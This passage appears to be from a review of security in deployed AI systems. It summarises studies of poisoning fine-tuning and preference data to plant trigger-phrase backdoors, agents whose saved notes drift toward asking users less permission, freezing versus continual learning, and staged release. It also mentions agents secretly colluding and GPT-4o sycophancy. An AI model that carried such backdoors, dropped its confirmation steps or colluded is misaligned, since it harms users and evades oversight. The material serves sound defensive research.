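User feedback is usually only one source of training data. A developer may first train a model on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then on preferences between answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when attackers corrupt both stages. The attackers can change the datasets directly, which gives them more power than a user who can only vote. They try to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appears but behave normally otherwise.

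The table shows how often the backdoor worked in a 1.7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and DPO. The first column gives the share of poisoned examples among those that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in preference data | Backdoor works |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

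Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90 per cent of the time immediately after fine-tuning. Preference training on clean data then appeared to remove the backdoor, but a small amount of poison in the preference data could bring it back, so Sanderson and colleagues conclude that it was only inactive.

They call the apparent safety of each stage the "single-attacker illusion". That term is overstated for DPO, since poisoning the preference data alone worked 92.8 per cent of the time. Their comparison of equal budgets is also imprecise, because it adds percentages of different datasets. There were only 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5 per cent of them is about 23.

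The term fits better when developers use preferences to train a separate reward model, which scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect, but poisoning both made the backdoor work in the larger models, though not in the smallest one. A developer who tested each dataset separately could have judged both attacks harmless.

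The attacks combine this way only if they use the same phrase. When two attackers used different phrases, the later attack dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect. The danger is therefore greatest when one attacker, or a coordinated group, can reach several stages of training.

### When memory drifts without an attacker

A personalised agent can change without any training, because it saves notes about its user and reads them in later sessions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ordinary conversations can make these notes dangerous. Suppose a user tells an agent to send one routine email without asking. If the agent records this as a general preference, it may later send a sensitive email without asking.

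The researchers tested OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in text files, with four different language models. One of the four, GPT-5.4, also wrote the test conversations, which consisted of 70 routine ones with 24 turns each and 280 versions that also contained one prompt injection. After each conversation, the researchers examined the changes to the agent's files for signs that it would ask permission less often, use more powerful tools or act more independently.

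Each file $f$ gets a severity from 0 to 3 for each of these risks, written $h_A$, $h_T$ and $h_U$. The *Harm Score* adds them up across the changed files:

$$HS=\sum_f W_f\,\frac{h_A(f)+h_T(f)+h_U(f)}{3}.$$

The weight $W_f$ is 3 for core files such as long-term memory, and 2 or 1 for less influential ones. So if a change to one core file has a severity of 2 on two of the risks and 0 on the third, it scores 4.

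| Model | Routine conversations | Conversations with an injection (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Routine conversations scored about as high as those with injections. Ordinary use may be surprisingly risky, but the injections may also have been weak, or the score may measure them poorly. Xu and colleagues built the conversations around seven patterns, including one called "confirmation erosion", so they may produce more drift than typical use would. Another 50 conversations, which they expanded from real chats, scored lower but still led to some risky changes. When seven people reviewed 40 changes, the Harm Score caught 87 per cent of those that most reviewers considered risky, but it often flagged minor ones too. The score is based on what the agent writes down, so it doesn't measure how often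 the agent would go on to do something harmful.

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence, StateGuard, in which other language models check each change to the files and undo the risky ones. The strongest version, a majority vote of three models, reduced the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed only 4 to 5 per cent of risky changes. It cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it undid 49 to 61 per cent of harmless changes, so an agent that used it would lose much of what its user wanted it to keep.

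Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of undoing them automatically. That would preserve more useful memories, but users may approve changes without reading them carefully. In the study described earlier, few of the paid developers refused a clearly dangerous command, and a small change to an agent's notes is much easier to overlook.

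## Freezing, updating and testing a deployed policy

Live feedback can improve or corrupt a policy, so an operator has to decide whether the policy should keep learning after deployment. Most operators freeze it, but Behdin and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake.

### The case for continual learning

Their argument starts from the "Big World Hypothesis", which holds that the real world is too complex for any agent to represent fully. Training therefore usually ends before the agent has found the best policy. The world then changes in four ways:

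- **The agent's own actions** alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes.
- **Outside conditions** shift with the seasons, the market or the age of the hardware.
- **Goals** change when operators or regulators want something different.
- **New situations** arise that training didn't cover, including rare disasters.

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent that still receives a reward after deployment should keep learning from it. Otherwise its performance declines, recovers when someone orders retraining, and then declines again. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while a policy that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also report that Lyft's matching algorithm, which learns from live results, brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

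They concede that some systems need no updates. A program that has solved checkers, for example, can't improve by playing more. They also accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, so part of the dispute is about whether the agent or its engineers should decide when to update.

Their position applies only where the reward signal "can be trusted", and they count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable. The reliability of these signals is doubtful when people can gain by misleading the learner. Even honest votes from ChatGPT users helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The pendulum is also weak evidence for settings with opponents, because a rusting joint doesn't adapt to defeat the policy.

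### The case for freezing

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification". After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which refer to one exact file. Retraining normally produces a different file, so someone has to repeat the tests. At Composer's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, there would be about 67 newer checkpoints by the time a two-week review finished.

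Freezing also stops attackers from using live feedback to change the weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could become unsafe through continual learning if malicious users poison its data or it accidentally unlearns its safety training. But freezing doesn't remove a backdoor that an attacker planted before release, and tests that lack the trigger phrase won't reveal it.

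Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry safety risks. Opponents can also probe a frozen policy for as long as they like. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a flaw. The attacker then needs 100 days on average to find one. If the policy stays frozen for a year, the attacker can expect to have a working exploit for about 268 days of that year. If the operator replaces the policy every 30 days and each replacement makes old exploits useless, the figure falls to about 50 days.

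The chance of finding at least one flaw during the year is 97 per cent whether or not the policy is replaced frequently. Frequent replacement helps only if old exploits stop working on the new policy, and they may not. KataGo's developer retrained the program against known attacks, and new attackers still beat it by similar means.

A frozen policy can still be unpredictable if it randomises its actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes ARMOR, a security system at Los Angeles International Airport that made the defender a Stackelberg leader with a randomised strategy. An attacker who watches such a defender for months can learn the probabilities but not the next day's choice. Randomness offers less protection against spammers, who lose almost nothing when a filter blocks a message and can try again.

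### Compromises

**Periodic releases** give the operator time to test each version. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model known as Astra 6.1 because internal tests showed that it didn't meet safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). This is good evidence that the tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss.

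Malware detectors also rely on periodic retraining. *Retrofit* (2025) points out that a model retrained without its old data tends to forget its earlier training, which could let attackers reuse old malware. Liu and colleagues measured this forgetting in a language model. After five later updates, the model retained 19 per cent of what it had learned from its first task, or 85 per cent if each update also included samples from earlier tasks.

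They also propose a way to update a model without losing the tested version. The released file stores each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, and training may move a weight only within the range that rounds to its stored level. If everything from 0.15 to 0.25 rounds to 0.20, for example, a weight stored as 0.20 may move to 0.23 but not to 0.26. The operator keeps the changes in a separate file, and removing them restores the released model exactly.

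Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original tests still apply to the updated model. Limits on each weight don't guarantee sensible behaviour either. In one failed run, every weight stayed within its range, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached 2.1 million, compared with about 11 or 29 for a released model, depending on the text.

**Frozen weights with changing safeguards** let the operator respond faster by updating the model's filters, instructions or permissions, as OpenAI first did with GPT-4o. But a new safeguard can create new weaknesses, as when Anthropic's cyberattack classifier routed requests to an older model that was easier to attack. An agent with frozen weights can also still learn from feedback on its work, which is the subject of *Learning on the Job* (2026).

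**Limits on each user's influence** make poisoning harder. If an attack needs 100 poisoned examples and each account can contribute only five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. *Differential privacy* sets a more formal limit. It adds noise to training so that including or excluding one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends it for protecting users' data across repeated updates.

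The same limit restricts what a poisoner can achieve. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one user can raise the probability of a bad result by at most 11 per cent in a single update. If 30 successive updates use that user's data, which takes about six days at Composer's pace, the limit rises to a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. With a hundred fake accounts in a single update, it rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so this protection is much weaker against organised groups.

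### Why past data can't settle the question

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Standard methods assume that the people in the data would have behaved the same way under either policy.

The fraud team chooses what share of payments to inspect. Suppose it has been inspecting 10 per cent and has recorded an average reward of 0.48 for inspections and 0.52 for other payments. The table compares estimates based on these records with the results after criminals have responded to each policy.

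| Share inspected | Estimate from past data | Average reward after criminals respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 25% | 0.510 | 0.525 |

The estimates rank the three policies in the reverse of their true order. More of the same data wouldn't help, because it would describe only criminals who faced a 10 per cent inspection rate.

*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) notes that research on changing data often considers only shifts that don't depend on the policy. It contrasts policies that withstand any shift of a limited size with policies that anticipate the particular shift they will cause. The fraud team needs the second kind, so it needs some model of how criminals respond.

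### Forecasting change that past actions caused

The example of the robot that wears out its motors by running comes from Chandak and colleagues, who propose a method called OPEN for forecasting a policy's performance in such cases. They divide time into episodes, such as the robot's working days, and let the environment in episode $i$, written $M_i$, differ from one episode to the next. They write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average return that policy $\pi$ would earn in episode $i$.

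Their main assumption is that the environment may change, but the way it changes stays fixed. If $\pi$ would earn $j$ in the current episode, then $j$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent actually uses are enough to predict what $\pi$ would earn in the next one:

$$\Pr(J_{i+1}(\pi)=j'\mid M_i=m;\pi')=\Pr(J_{i+1}(\pi)=j'\mid J_i(\pi)=j;\pi').$$

The robot satisfies this condition if each run always lowers the next day's returns by 5 per cent. A more general version allows the prediction to use several past episodes. OPEN then works as follows:

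1. It estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. To do this, it multiplies the rewards by $\rho_i$, the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the robot used to run on 20 per cent of days and would now run on 80 per cent, each run counts four times and each walk counts a quarter.
2. It corrects for the fact that the old policy caused the wear. It multiplies the estimate for each following episode by $\rho_i$ as well, so days that follow a run also count four times.
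3. It fits a relationship between performance in one episode and the next. Noise in the estimates would make this relationship look too weak. If the noise were as large as the performance itself, ordinary regression would halve the result, and a robot that keeps 95 per cent of its performance each day would seem to keep only 47.5 per cent. OPEN reduces this bias by first predicting each estimate from the one before.
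4. It applies the fitted relationship repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the fitted relationship approaches the true one as data accumulate, if the relationships involved are linear and the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take.

They tested OPEN on four simulated problems: the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, a diabetes patient whose body changes regardless of treatment, and a fleet of air ambulances that wear out with use while the number of urgent calls varies. OPEN often forecast much better than methods that ignored change or attributed all of it to outside causes. In one run with the robot, it used 2,000 episodes of mostly walking to predict that a policy with more running would decline faster.

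OPEN's errors were sometimes large when the environment changed quickly. It also gives a single estimate with no margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it in this form in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible".

None of these problems includes a strategic opponent, who could break the method's assumptions in several ways. An opponent could hide what is about to change. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that degrades without any visible effect until it fails. A fraudster who has found a flaw and is waiting to use it is similarly hard to detect, because the bank's past losses look normal. Opponents can also buy new tools or change tactics, so the way they respond doesn't stay fixed.

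OPEN's weights rely on the environment reacting only to what the agent has done. Criminals with a private copy of a bank's fraud detector could violate this assumption by working out how the detector would treat payments they haven't yet made. Their response would then depend on the policy itself, and reweighting the bank's past actions can't reproduce that response.

### Estimating how people respond

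*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the response rule directly. It considers a bank whose loan applicants change their finances to qualify. Two people who started with different finances may submit identical applications, so the bank can't tell from the applications who has changed what.

In their scheme, the bank sees each person's original application before it discloses anything. It then gives rejected applicants several recommendations, each with its probability of approval. An applicant chooses the option $x$ with the highest value of

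$$\pi(x)-\alpha\,d(x,x^b),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of approval, $d$ is the effort needed to get from the original application $x^b$ to $x$, and $\alpha$ is how much the applicant minds the effort. The bank knows $d$ but not $\alpha$.

Suppose an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of approval without any changes. Paying off some debt takes 1 unit of effort and raises the chance to 50 per cent, while paying off more takes 3 units and raises it to 70 per cent. Someone who chooses the smaller repayment must have an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, while someone who chooses the larger one must have an $\alpha$ below 0.1. The bank can use many such choices to estimate how $\alpha$ varies among applicants and predict how they would respond to a different lending policy.

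Vo and colleagues tested this with simulated applicants, some of them based on German credit records. Their estimates approached the true values as the data grew, but estimates that used the wrong distribution of $\alpha$ stayed wrong. When 1,000 applicants sometimes ignored the recommendations and changed their applications at random, the resulting error also shrank. But only the number of ordinary applicants grew, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the share of applicants who sometimes made random changes stayed constant.

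The method is better suited to honest applicants than to fraudsters, who can lie on the first application and have no reason to choose from the bank's list.

### Tests with opponents that adapt

Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation *dynamic* if the other parties in it change their behaviour in response to the policy under test. Adding more scenarios to a fixed test doesn't make it dynamic. The designer has to decide how the opponents learn, how many steps ahead they reason and what kind of equilibrium the test should measure. The scores must also be comparable between runs and systems. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing approach meets all of these requirements, and tests of dangerous capabilities typically use scripted opponents.

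Adaptive tests can find weaknesses that fixed tests miss, before any real user is at risk. But the results depend on the opponent. When Anthropic used a stronger automated attacker, the ranking of two of its models reversed. McFadden and colleagues found that their simulated network defenders did much worse against unfamiliar attackers, and recommend also testing agents against strategies absent from their training.

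Testing one agent at a time also misses failures that arise between agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, for example by secretly colluding or passing injected instructions to one another.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users, then gives it to more users if nothing goes wrong. This quickly reveals common faults, but rare ones take longer. If a fault affects 1 in 100,000 sessions and the first stage has 10,000 sessions a day, the operator needs about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

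A patient opponent may wait for the full release. Suppose an exploit would be worth $V$ against all users, and the operator fixes the flaw soon after anyone uses it. Attacking when a share $s$ of users has the new version earns about $sV$. Waiting earns $qV$ on average, where $q$ is the chance that the flaw will still be there, and still unknown to the operator, at full release. Waiting pays when

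$$q>s.$$

If 1 per cent of users have the new version, the attacker should wait even if the flaw has only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Once 50 per cent of users have it, the same attacker should attack immediately. A first stage without attacks is therefore weak evidence that a version is secure. Competition between attackers makes waiting less attractive, because someone else may use the flaw first.

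### Comparison groups

An operator can keep some users on the old policy and compare them with those on the new one. Outside changes such as a seasonal surge in spam affect both groups, so the comparison can separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the new policy.

Comparing two groups works less well when both face the same opponents. The figures in this invented example are the number of spam messages per hundred that reach users.

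| Situation | New filter | Old filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with 5% of users on the new filter | 2 | 5 |
| After release, with 5% of users on the old filter | 6 | 3 |

During the trial, spammers still write for the old filter, so the new one looks better by 3. After the release, they write for the new filter, and it looks worse by 3. If nothing else has changed, the real effect of replacing the old filter with the new one is an increase from 5 to 6.

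*Switchback* experiments alternate the whole system between two policies instead of splitting the users. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft ran extensive switchback tests before releasing its learning algorithm worldwide. The design suits a ride-hailing service because each match affects the others. But if opponents take a week to adapt and the policy changes every day, they never fully respond to either version. Longer periods give them time to respond but make it more likely that outside changes will distort the comparison.

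Any comparison is limited to what the operator measures. Users in OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it.

### Rollback

*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version. It limits how long a bad update stays in use, as it did with GPT-4o, but someone has to notice the problem first.

The operator also needs to know which version to restore. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping fallback policies, but they also advise treating checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which could make a clean version harder to identify. If an operator that updates every five hours discovers a poisoning attack after 30 days, it has to consider 144 checkpoints. Restoring the last clean one also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

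Restoring an earlier policy doesn't restore the environment. Behdin and colleagues make the more general point that a learning agent can never return to an earlier point in its history. A rollback can't recall an email the agent has sent or recover data it has leaked. If the agent keeps notes, the operator has to restore those separately. Opponents also remember what they have learned, so a provider that restores last month's spam filter also restores every flaw spammers had found in it.
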